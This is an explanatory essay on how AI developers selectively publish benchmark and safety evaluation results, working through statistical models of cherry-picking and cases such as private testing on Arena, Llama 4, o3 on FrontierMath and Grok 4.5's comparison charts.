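# Selective publication of AI evaluation results, and whether cherry-picking requires intent

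## What choices lie between running an evaluation and publishing it?

Companies that build AI models test them constantly, before and after release, and publish only some of the results. This is called selective publication, whatever the reason for it. It matters even when every published number is correct, because customers use the published results to choose a model, and regulators and researchers use them to judge whether a model is safe. Critics often call it cherry-picking, which means showing the favourable evidence and leaving out the rest. People disagree about whether that charge is fair only if someone knew what the missing results would have changed, or meant to mislead.

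Outsiders can rarely see the choices. Results appear in company blogs, leaderboards, benchmark papers and the long documents that accompany a model's release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers 101,843 results for 5,816 models into one format, says that readers cannot reliably tell what a report omits. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

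### The basic terms

An evaluation is a test of an AI model that yields a reportable result, such as a score, a rate or an expert's judgement. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the simplest case, in which the tester gives the model an input and applies a grading rule to the output. For example, the tester might ask for a bug fix and then check whether the program works. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare models. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 hard questions across dozens of subjects. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) add in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that a research community typically chooses a benchmark as its shared standard.

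Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as completing scientific work at the command line. Safety evaluations measure whether it could cause harm, through either dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. OpenAI, for instance, tests whether its models respond safely in difficult conversations about self-harm. The two overlap, since a test of whether a model can break into software measures both a skill and a danger. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail or misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that probe the model, read its answers and change tactics over several turns.

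A system card is a developer's report on a model's evaluations and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* as a detailed report of its work on the model's safety risks before deployment, while Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes the company's cards as simple overviews of how it designed and evaluated each model.

The harness is the software around the model during a test, which sets its prompts, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. Claude Code, which lets a model read files and run commands, can serve as a harness. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for example by rewriting an instruction that the model keeps misreading. Too little elicitation makes a test underestimate the model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network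 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

### One model, from test to page

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, Larch, in three weeks. Its evaluation team first has to decide which tests to run. The International Network advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they pick a test, and warns that automated grading leads them to favour whatever a machine can score. If the team chooses thirty benchmarks and a dozen safety evaluations, it has already limited what anyone can learn about Larch before there are any results to publish or withhold.

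The company also has to choose which version of Larch to report on. Training leaves behind a series of snapshots, and the company can test each with its safeguards on or off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, and Anthropic published both scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing at the time of use. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. The version with the famous result may also not be the one on sale. The research group Epoch AI tested Google's public Deep Think model, and its report, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's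 math capabilities*, notes that a different variant had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The harness, meaning the setup and tools a model is tested with, can affect its score more than the model version does. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, and 86.2% with an image-cropping tool and a place to run code. Both figures are true, and Anthropic reports both, but a company that published only one would give readers a very different impression of the model depending on which it chose.

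Effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers, raise the same problem. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the model that way, and its capability assessments at the highest, to find the upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but the two sets of results describe the model at different settings.

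Evaluators also choose how many attempts a model gets and how to score them. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, a measure known as pass@k. The chance that it succeeds every time is *p*^*k*, which Anthropic writes as pass^k. A model that has a 75% chance of solving each task on any try would score 98% if it needed one success in three tries and 42% if it needed three. The choice affects safety results too. OpenAI counts a model as robust against *n* attacks only if it withstands all of them, so a model that resists 99% of single attacks would survive a hundred independent ones about 37% of the time. The scoring method can also change within one document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives every model credit for one success in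 eight attempts on a physics benchmark, but reports the Chemistry Olympiad score as an average over eight runs.

By now Larch's team has many runs, some of which crashed or used the wrong settings, and it must decide which to keep. Discarding a broken run is good practice. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and on 22 September replaced the scores for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Keeping the best of many working configurations needs more care, because a team that tunes and reports on the same questions may be publishing its luckiest configuration. The International Network tells evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on one set of questions, report results from another, and keep a record of every setting they tried and dropped.

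Sometimes a developer chooses which setting to report but also discloses the results from the others. Anthropic's standard configuration for the Fable 5.1 card is maximum effort, yet the score it quotes for FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, comes from medium effort, where the model does best. Anthropic includes a chart of the scores at every effort level and explains that they fall at the higher levels because the model starts making small edits nobody asked for.

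Larch also needs competitors' scores to compare with its own. Companies mostly copy these from the competitors' reports or from public leaderboards, which leaves gaps. In the Fable 5.1 summary table, six of the fourteen cells for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are blank. Copied scores can also be out of date. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus at launch with GPT-4 scores from March 2023. OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks both models had been tested on. Chan still thought the overall verdict in favour of Opus was about right. Unequal comparisons do not always favour the publisher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports the company's own Mathematical Olympiad result from one attempt, but the results beside it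 from the best of 32.

Finally, the team decides what to publish and where. Perhaps twelve of Larch's thirty benchmark scores go into the main table, one of them also into the headline of the announcement, six into an appendix, and twelve nowhere. Real model cards also divide results by prominence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has a results table and refers readers to a separate web page for additional benchmarks and methods. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 trails its predecessor, Fable 5, by 1.3 points on the larger set of tasks and 2.6 on the smaller. Anthropic's card includes that comparison in the body but not in the summary table. This omission is weak evidence of favorable selection, because the same table includes several benchmarks on which Fable 5.1 loses to an older model and leaves out FrontierSWE, where Fable 5.1 came first.

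### Fabrication, contamination, selection, burying

Suppose Larch scored 61% on a popular coding benchmark and 34% on a harder one. If the company reports 71% for the popular benchmark, it has fabricated a result. Chan thinks this kind of fraud is rare.

With contamination, by contrast, Larch really did score 71%, but its training data contained the questions, so the score is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. This can happen by accident and without the developer knowing. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath, whose 49 problems came from research papers posted in June 2026. Its training data ran up to the same month. The model scored 91.33%, but Anthropic had not checked for overlap and wrote that "some contamination cannot be ruled out."

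In selection, every number is genuine and measures what it should, but the company publishes the 61% and withholds the 34%. In burying, it also publishes the 34%, but on page 180, in a footnote, or in wording that few readers will understand. Chan's example is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. The company reported a score of 88.7% on a general-knowledge benchmark, using a prompt that told the model to reason step by step, and compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned the prompt but did not make clear that the other models were tested without one.

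Selective publication concerns selection and burying, which the usual checks do not detect. An auditor who compares the printed score with the test logs will catch a fabricated number, and a fresh set of questions will often expose contamination, but Larch's 61% would pass both checks.

Other sciences call unpublished results the "file drawer", after Rosenthal (1979). In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal observed that nobody can tell how many studies researchers have run but never reported. In the extreme case Rosenthal described, journals publish the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the 95% that found nothing stay in file drawers at the lab.

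### Good reasons to leave a result out

No developer could publish every result, and some aren't worth publishing. For example, a test may be saturated, meaning the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) from the Astra card for this reason, and said so. But saturation is a better reason to stop featuring a test than to stop running it. Anthropic recommends that developers keep running tests their models have mastered, because a sudden fall in the score means something has broken.

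Tests can also be faulty. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, and Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the tests meant to check the copy. That rule is easy to defend because it does not depend on how Claude did. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, Anthropic found that the hidden tests rejected some valid solutions by Fable 5.1. A developer has an obvious motive to reach that conclusion about its own model, but Anthropic left the score at 67.4% and added a note.

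Hazardous information is a stronger reason for secrecy. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The transcripts behind that judgement should not be published, nor should the details of an attack that still gets past a model's safeguards. But this justifies withholding the answers and methods, and seldom the score or the fact that the test took place. A milder version of the argument applies to benchmark questions, which evaluators often keep private so that future models are not trained on them.

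Cost mostly explains why a developer did not run a test, or ran only part of it. Anthropic used a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files in BenchCAD, an engineering-design benchmark, because it had previously found that the score on such a sample is within 0.01 of the full score. Once a result exists, publishing it takes little time or money, although checking it to the standard of a public document may take more.

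A company also has to choose how long its card should be. The Fable 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a reviewer who makes a tradition of reading each new card, warns that it will gloss over whatever has not changed much. A company has to cut material if it wants people to read its card, and publishing everything may bury bad news unintentionally.

### Distortion, knowledge and intent

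The 34% that Larch's makers left out raises three separate questions. The first is whether the published results suggest something that the full set would not. The second is whether anyone knew that they did, and the third is whether anyone intended it.

Leaving out a result can distort the picture of a model whether or not anyone knows it does or intends to mislead. The harness may have crashed twice during the harder benchmark, leading an engineer to dismiss the score as unreliable when it was in fact sound. In that case, nobody knew the picture was distorted. Or the engineer may have rerun the test cleanly, got 35%, seen that this made Larch look much weaker than the main table did, and cut it anyway because the table was full. The engineer then knew about the distortion but didn't wish to mislead anyone. Or a manager may have removed the score so that buyers would go on believing that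 Larch was ahead of its rivals. The published page is the same in all three cases. The manager's plan could also fail. If Larch's rivals had done equally badly on the harder benchmark, restoring the result wouldn't change Larch's standing, so the manager would have intended to mislead but caused little or no distortion.

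## How far can a selection of true results mislead?

Larch's makers left out one bad score. A company with many results to choose from can mislead readers much more, even if every number it publishes is correct.

### Eight straight wins between equal models

Suppose Larch and a rival, Rowan, are equally good. Larch's developer compares them on 20 benchmarks and publishes the results for eight. The score difference on each benchmark is due to chance and independent of the others. The differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than 2 points in either direction.

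Two points is a realistic amount of noise. In the 60,000 runs behind *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, varied from run to run with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. The randomness in the models' answers alone therefore gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of at least √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also includes noise from the choice of benchmark questions, although giving both models the same questions removes part of it.

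Larch wins each benchmark with probability one half, so the 20 results are like 20 coin tosses. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of wins and losses, and 137,980 of them (13%) have seven wins or fewer. In the other 87%, Larch has at least eight wins, so its developer can publish a table of eight wins and no losses. If the developer had named the eight benchmarks in advance, the chance of winning them all would have been 1 in 256.

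Rowan's developer has the same 87% chance. There is a 74% chance that Larch wins between eight and twelve benchmarks, in which case each company can pick eight results from the same 20 and publish only wins for its own model.

To find the size of the apparent lead, rank the 20 differences from Larch's best to its worst. For 20 draws from a bell curve, the largest is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, and the next seven are 1.41, 1.13, 0.92, 0.75, 0.59, 0.45 and 0.31. These eight numbers add up to 7.43, so their average is 0.93 standard deviations, or 1.9 points. (This counts every case, including the 13% in which the eighth-best result is a loss.)

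A standard significance test would make the selected results more misleading, because it would treat the eight benchmarks as a fair sample. Under that assumption, their average would have a standard error of 1/√8, or 0.35 standard deviations. Larch's lead is 2.6 times that, and two equal models would show a lead that large only about 0.4% of the time.

Meng, in *The biggest enemy to reliable evidence from Data Science*, gives a formula for the size of the random sample that would be as informative as a selected one: *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ², where *f* is the share of cases included in the selected sample and ρ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it was included. Meng's example is 10,000 COVID tests in New York State. If people at high risk are slightly more likely to get tested, so that ρ is 0.005, those tests are about as informative as 20 random ones. In Larch's table, *f*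 is 0.4 and ρ is a little under 0.8, so the eight benchmarks are about as informative about all 20 as one picked at random.

### Correlated benchmarks and unequal models

Luck can also be shared across benchmarks. For example, one harness setting might happen to suit Larch on all of them. The developer then has less to gain by choosing. If each pair of score differences has a correlation of *r*, the average of the best eight shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 1.9 points to 1.3. Every number of wins from 0 to 20 is equally likely at that correlation, so the chance of having at least eight wins to publish is 13 in 21, or 62%. At a correlation of 1, the 20 benchmarks act as one, so choosing among them gains nothing.

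Benchmark scores correlate strongly. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests taken by 591 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Neither figure is a suitable value for *r*, because both are high largely because some models are better than others at nearly everything. That common factor cancels out between two models of equal general ability, so the differences a developer can select from come from noise and each model's particular strengths.

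If the models truly differ, selection adds the same 1.9 points to the true difference. The table's figures hold when noise is independent and the true lead is the same on all 20 benchmarks.

| Larch's true lead | Chance that Larch has eight wins to publish | Average of Larch's best eight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 0.8% | −0.1 points |
| −1 point | 25% | +0.9 points |
| 0 | 87% | +1.9 points |
| +1 point | 99.8% | +2.9 points |

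Choosing among noisy results can make a tie, and sometimes a small deficit, look like a clear lead. It cannot hide a deficit that is large on every benchmark.

### Real wins on unrepresentative tests

Most models are further ahead or behind on some tasks than on others. If Larch really is better than Rowan at reading charts and worse at everything else, a table of chart benchmarks will show wins that hold up no matter how often people repeat the tests. Publishing only those benchmarks can then hide a much larger deficit.

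In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), Dau, Bagnall and colleagues deliberately built a misleading report from true results. They maintain a collection of datasets for classifying time series such as heartbeats, and had noticed that many papers reported results on only some of them. Their mock report presents a new method that beats a standard one on all 20 datasets in its table. The method discards the first quarter of each series and then applies the standard method. On the full 85 datasets, it wins on 19 and loses or draws on 66. (A win requires the error rate to fall by at least one percentage point, and one of the 20 in the table falls short.) On one dataset, its accuracy is 23 points worse.

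In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how many forecasting methods could be made to look good by carefully choosing the datasets. They ranked 13 methods, from simple statistical rules to neural networks, by forecasting error on 13 standard datasets. Then they looked for the subsets of one to six datasets on which each method did best, since papers in the field typically used three to six.

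By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could present any of six of the 13 methods (46%) as the best, and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, 54% could be presented as the best and 92% as among the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%, though 77% of the methods could still make the top three with six. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but it could come out best on a selection of as many as five.

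These percentages are upper limits, because the study counts a method if any of the 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13 works, whether or not anyone would publish that selection. They also come from forecasting methods, whose rankings changed a great deal from one dataset to the next, so they shouldn't be applied to today's general-purpose models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which studies language models, describes 100 simulations that drew 1,000-question tests in four different ways. Changing the mix of subjects could change which of two models scored higher, even when the overall order of the leaderboard held.

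### Why publishing half the results is not enough

Komiyama and Maehara (2018) show in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* that demanding more results does not always prevent cherry-picking. They imagine a reporter who tests a new algorithm on many datasets and chooses which results to publish after seeing them all. The new algorithm is no better than the old one.

A reporter who publishes a single result can choose it from tests on many datasets. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false win on *N* independent datasets is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*N*, the same form as pass@k. That is 5% for one dataset, 51% for 14 and 64% for 20.

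Suppose the rules require the reporter to publish half of all results. About half will be above zero by luck, so the reporter publishes those. Their average is about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, however many there are. But the threshold for significance falls as the number of published results grows, because an average of more unselected results is more precise. The threshold is 1.645/√*n* standard deviations for *n* results, or 0.52 for ten and 0.16 for a hundred. A larger table therefore makes the false claim look more convincing. Komiyama and Maehara prove this for any share below one half, provided the number of published results is large enough. Publishing a higher share can also mislead. The best 75 of 100 results average about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, and the threshold for 75 results is 0.19.

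One of the two corrections Komiyama and Maehara consider is a stricter test, which compares the published average with what the best results would average by luck alone. To pass, Larch's eight wins would have to average well above 0.93 standard deviations, whereas the ordinary test requires 0.58. But readers can apply the stricter test only if they know how many results the reporter chose from, and it misses many real but modest improvements.

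They prefer the other correction, which they call an inspector. The reporter publishes as usual but must claim at least a minimum improvement. The inspector then runs the same comparison on fresh datasets from the same source. If the published average is higher than the fresh one by more than chance would explain, the inspector concludes that the reporter selected which results to publish. The inspector doesn't need to know how many results the reporter left out, or why.

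An experiment on 66 real datasets compared logistic regression, a simple method, with gradient-boosted trees. The trees did better on average, but a reporter who published only the results from the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression could claim it was the better method, with a p-value of about 0.0026. An inspector who drew five datasets at random caught the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. This was an easy case because the inspector drew from the same 66 datasets. To check AI models this way, an inspector would need access to the model and a pool of tests that both sides accept as representative.

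### The best of many versions

A developer can also choose among versions of a model. If several versions are equally good and their scores vary only by luck, the best score will be too high, and the excess grows with the number of versions. It averages 0.56 standard deviations for two versions, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the best of 27 versions will look 4 points better than it is, on average, and the best of five will look 2.3 points better.

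Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use 27 versions as their reference number because Meta privately tested that many on a public leaderboard before one release. They point out that versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. In their scenarios, testing 27 such versions increases the lead needed to be convincing by the same amount as testing 5 to 19 independent ones.

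That correlation is hard to estimate because the result can depend on how scores are combined. In one family of models, Yang and Chen got 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores, which is closer to how leaderboards rank models. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the noise in that average.

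Outsiders don't know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could survive. A given lead might hold up against 17 hidden versions, but not 27, if every pair of versions has a correlation of at least 0.56. They also examined 394 claims that one model beat the next-ranked model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no selection. For those pairs, it hardly matters whether a developer picked its best version, because the gap was too small to mean much.

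Ranking models on a leaderboard has a similar effect, because the top model is likely to be both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. Two models shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%, a score estimated to be about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, including seven times by less than 0.9 points.

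### What a published result is worth to a reader

In Bayesian terms, a reader who sees an evaluation report should update by multiplying their prior odds that the model is strong by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the report if the model is strong divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is weak. Because the report depends on the developer's selection rule as well as on the model, both probabilities should take the rule into account, as P(report | hypothesis, selection rule). *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with coin flips. A listener who is told that the fourth flip came up heads should ask how likely the speaker was to say so, as well as how likely the coin was to land heads.

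Suppose a strong model passes a certain kind of test with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.5. If the developer ran one test and would have published either result, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After seeing a pass, a reader who began at even odds should put the chance that the model is strong at 62%.

Now suppose the developer ran three tests and would publish one pass if it got any. A strong model fails all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, so it gets at least one pass with probability 0.992. A weak model does so with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The ratio falls to 0.992/0.875, about 1.13, and the reader's probability that the model is strong should rise only from 50% to 53%. With ten tests the ratio would be 1.001, and the published pass would be almost no evidence that the model is strong.

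These figures assume that the tests are independent for models of equal strength, so those that pass one test are no more likely to pass another. If a model always passed or failed all three tests together, running three would be the same as running one, and the ratio would again be 1.6.

A published pass can even count against the model. Suppose the developer ran three tests and publishes every pass but no failures. A reader who knows this and sees one published pass can infer that the model failed the other two tests. A strong model gets exactly one pass in three with probability 0.096 and a weak one with probability 0.375, a ratio of 0.26. A reader who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being strong should lower that to 20%.

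*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a later essay on the coin example, concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because someone who knows the selection rule is never misled by it, while someone who is wrong about the rule can be misled very badly. For example, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. A reporter whom everyone wrongly trusts to be impartial could report only those tails and convince people that the coin nearly always lands tails.

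Until recently, most Bayesian statisticians thought that selection required no adjustment, according to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020). That makes sense for a reader who can see all 20 of Larch's results, because the developer's choice of which eight to feature tells them nothing more about the model, but a reader who sees only those eight has to allow for how the developer chose them.

Most readers of a model announcement don't know how the developer chose which results to publish, but they can average over the possibilities. A reader who thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one test and published the result either way, or to have run three and looked for a pass, would expect to see a pass with probability 0.896 from a strong model and 0.688 from a weak one, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio would be lower if developers of weak models were more likely to keep testing until something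 passed.

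## How do developers choose which capability results to show?

Developers rarely publish their rules for choosing which capability results to show. A reader who knew a developer's rule could correct for it, but outsiders have to infer it from announcements and from the few places where there is evidence of unpublished tests.

### The benchmarks in an announcement

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. Four of the developers are Chinese and seven are American or European, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The announcements covered 139 releases and mentioned 231 different benchmarks.

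Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025 (problems from an American high-school mathematics competition), appeared in fewer than half of the releases, and the tenth most common in about a quarter. A buyer comparing two companies' models will often find few benchmarks that appear in both companies' announcements.

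These figures don't show that developers picked the benchmarks on which they did best. Some of the variety is innocent, because the study includes models that produce images, audio or video, for which a mathematics competition is hardly relevant. About 28% of the benchmarks also came out during 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. But the lack of a standard list makes selection easy, because readers won't notice that a benchmark is missing if they didn't expect to see it.

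Developers also choose what a benchmark is presented as measuring, so the same score can support different claims in different announcements. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have offered it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Companies increasingly write the benchmarks too. Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Industry's share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025 and 64.5% for those that Western developers used. In 36 cases, a developer tested its models on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company has good reason to write new tests when the old ones become too easy, but it can also design a test around its own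 model's strengths, which leaves it with no bad result to omit.

Known faults don't seem to deter developers from citing a popular benchmark. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that peer-reviewed literature contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that benchmark's mentions in announcements came after the report.

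Baack and colleagues looked at announcements and company blogs but not at system cards, so a result that seems missing may be in the card. This matters a great deal for safety, because none of the 231 benchmarks addresses it and developers mostly report safety results in system cards. The study also cannot detect tests that a company ran but never published. A developer that ran 15 benchmarks and published them all would look the same in this data as one that ran 60 and published the best 15.

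One way round this is to compare an announcement with someone else's list of benchmarks, as Chan did for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's launch post included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3, and a different subset from the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the missing four. That suspicion is reasonable, but it can't be settled without the missing scores.

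### Private testing on Arena

A developer can also report a standard benchmark but choose which version of its model to enter. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard where each visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores that work like chess ratings. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

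Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers entered many unreleased versions of their models on Arena under code names, collected votes on each, and then published the score of one version or none. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 such versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few votes.

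How much a developer gains from this depends on how far the versions' scores differ, and Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about that spread. The simulation in the body of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, but their summary gives about 100 points for only ten. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions and the second about 65. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from Arena's side, argues that the researchers chose the spread themselves and that this choice determines the result.

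Their experiments on the real leaderboard are better evidence. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

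Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to publish either copy will publish the one that scored 1,069, and readers will think the extra points reflect a better model.

Arena itself estimates that testing 50 versions would raise the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar initial gain. If 50 identical versions each received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best score would be about 14 points too high on average. The Aya models' scores had wider margins of error, about 20 points in either direction for the identical copies,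 so chance could move them further.

Most of the gain would therefore have to come from real differences between versions. Arena sees nothing wrong with that, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument for customers who can buy the winning version, but it is weaker when people use the leaderboard to compare a company that tried 27 versions with one that tried a single version. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the withdrawn scores, which the public could have used to see how well each company was doing at building useful models.

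The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena says it published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine in 2025. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules were public but few small developers knew how much testing they allowed.

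After the criticism, Arena said it would state that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena also planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Waiting for new votes would reduce the effect of luck, because those votes are not selected, but it would not reveal the hidden scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company could test, such as to three at a time. Arena's plan included neither. Their paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract there, *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" without naming Meta.

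### Llama 4

Arena's defence depends on the public getting the version that won. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the dispute, one possible explanation was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", slightly different from the one available to users. Such a version had an advantage because Arena's voters judge conversations.

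Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led generative AI at Meta, denied it and said the uneven quality people had noticed came from services still adjusting their software to the new model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team, and in the quoted remark he did not specify which models or benchmarks were involved.

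LeCun's account and Al-Dahle's denial can both be true. A company can keep every test question out of its training data and still submit a conversational version to Arena and use a different version for a mathematics test. Each score would be accurate for the version tested, but a customer who read them together would assume one model had earned them all. Choosing the best version for each benchmark also raises the scores more than choosing one version for the whole table, because no version has to be good at everything.

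### o3 and FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had passed 2% at the time. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%.

The lower score doesn't prove the higher one was false. OpenAI had said in December that it let the model use a great deal of computing, and the version it released in April differed from the one it had announced. Epoch AI also used a newer set of problems. The 25% was probably a real result, but it came from a system customers could not buy, so it was a poor guide to how well the released model would perform.

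OpenAI had also funded the creation of FrontierMath. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep this quiet until o3 came out. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. None of this explains the gap between the two scores, and Epoch AI published the lower one despite having taken OpenAI's money. But readers in December had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test on which it reported a record score.

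The numbers themselves are now history. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

### Grok 4.5

In July 2026 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with the programming-tool maker Cursor. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a chart released with the announcement showed the model outperforming Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several key benchmarks. Grok 4.5 did beat Opus on those benchmarks, but it lost on others. The table gives the coding results from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026).

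| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0, each developer's own harness | 62.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, one harness for all | 53% | 59% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 69.2% |

DeepSWE is a set of long programming tasks from the company Datacurve. The first chart in the announcement shows results from version 1.0, on which each model ran in its own developer's harness and Grok won by 6 points. On version 1.1, Datacurve ran every model in the same simple harness, and Grok lost by 6 points.

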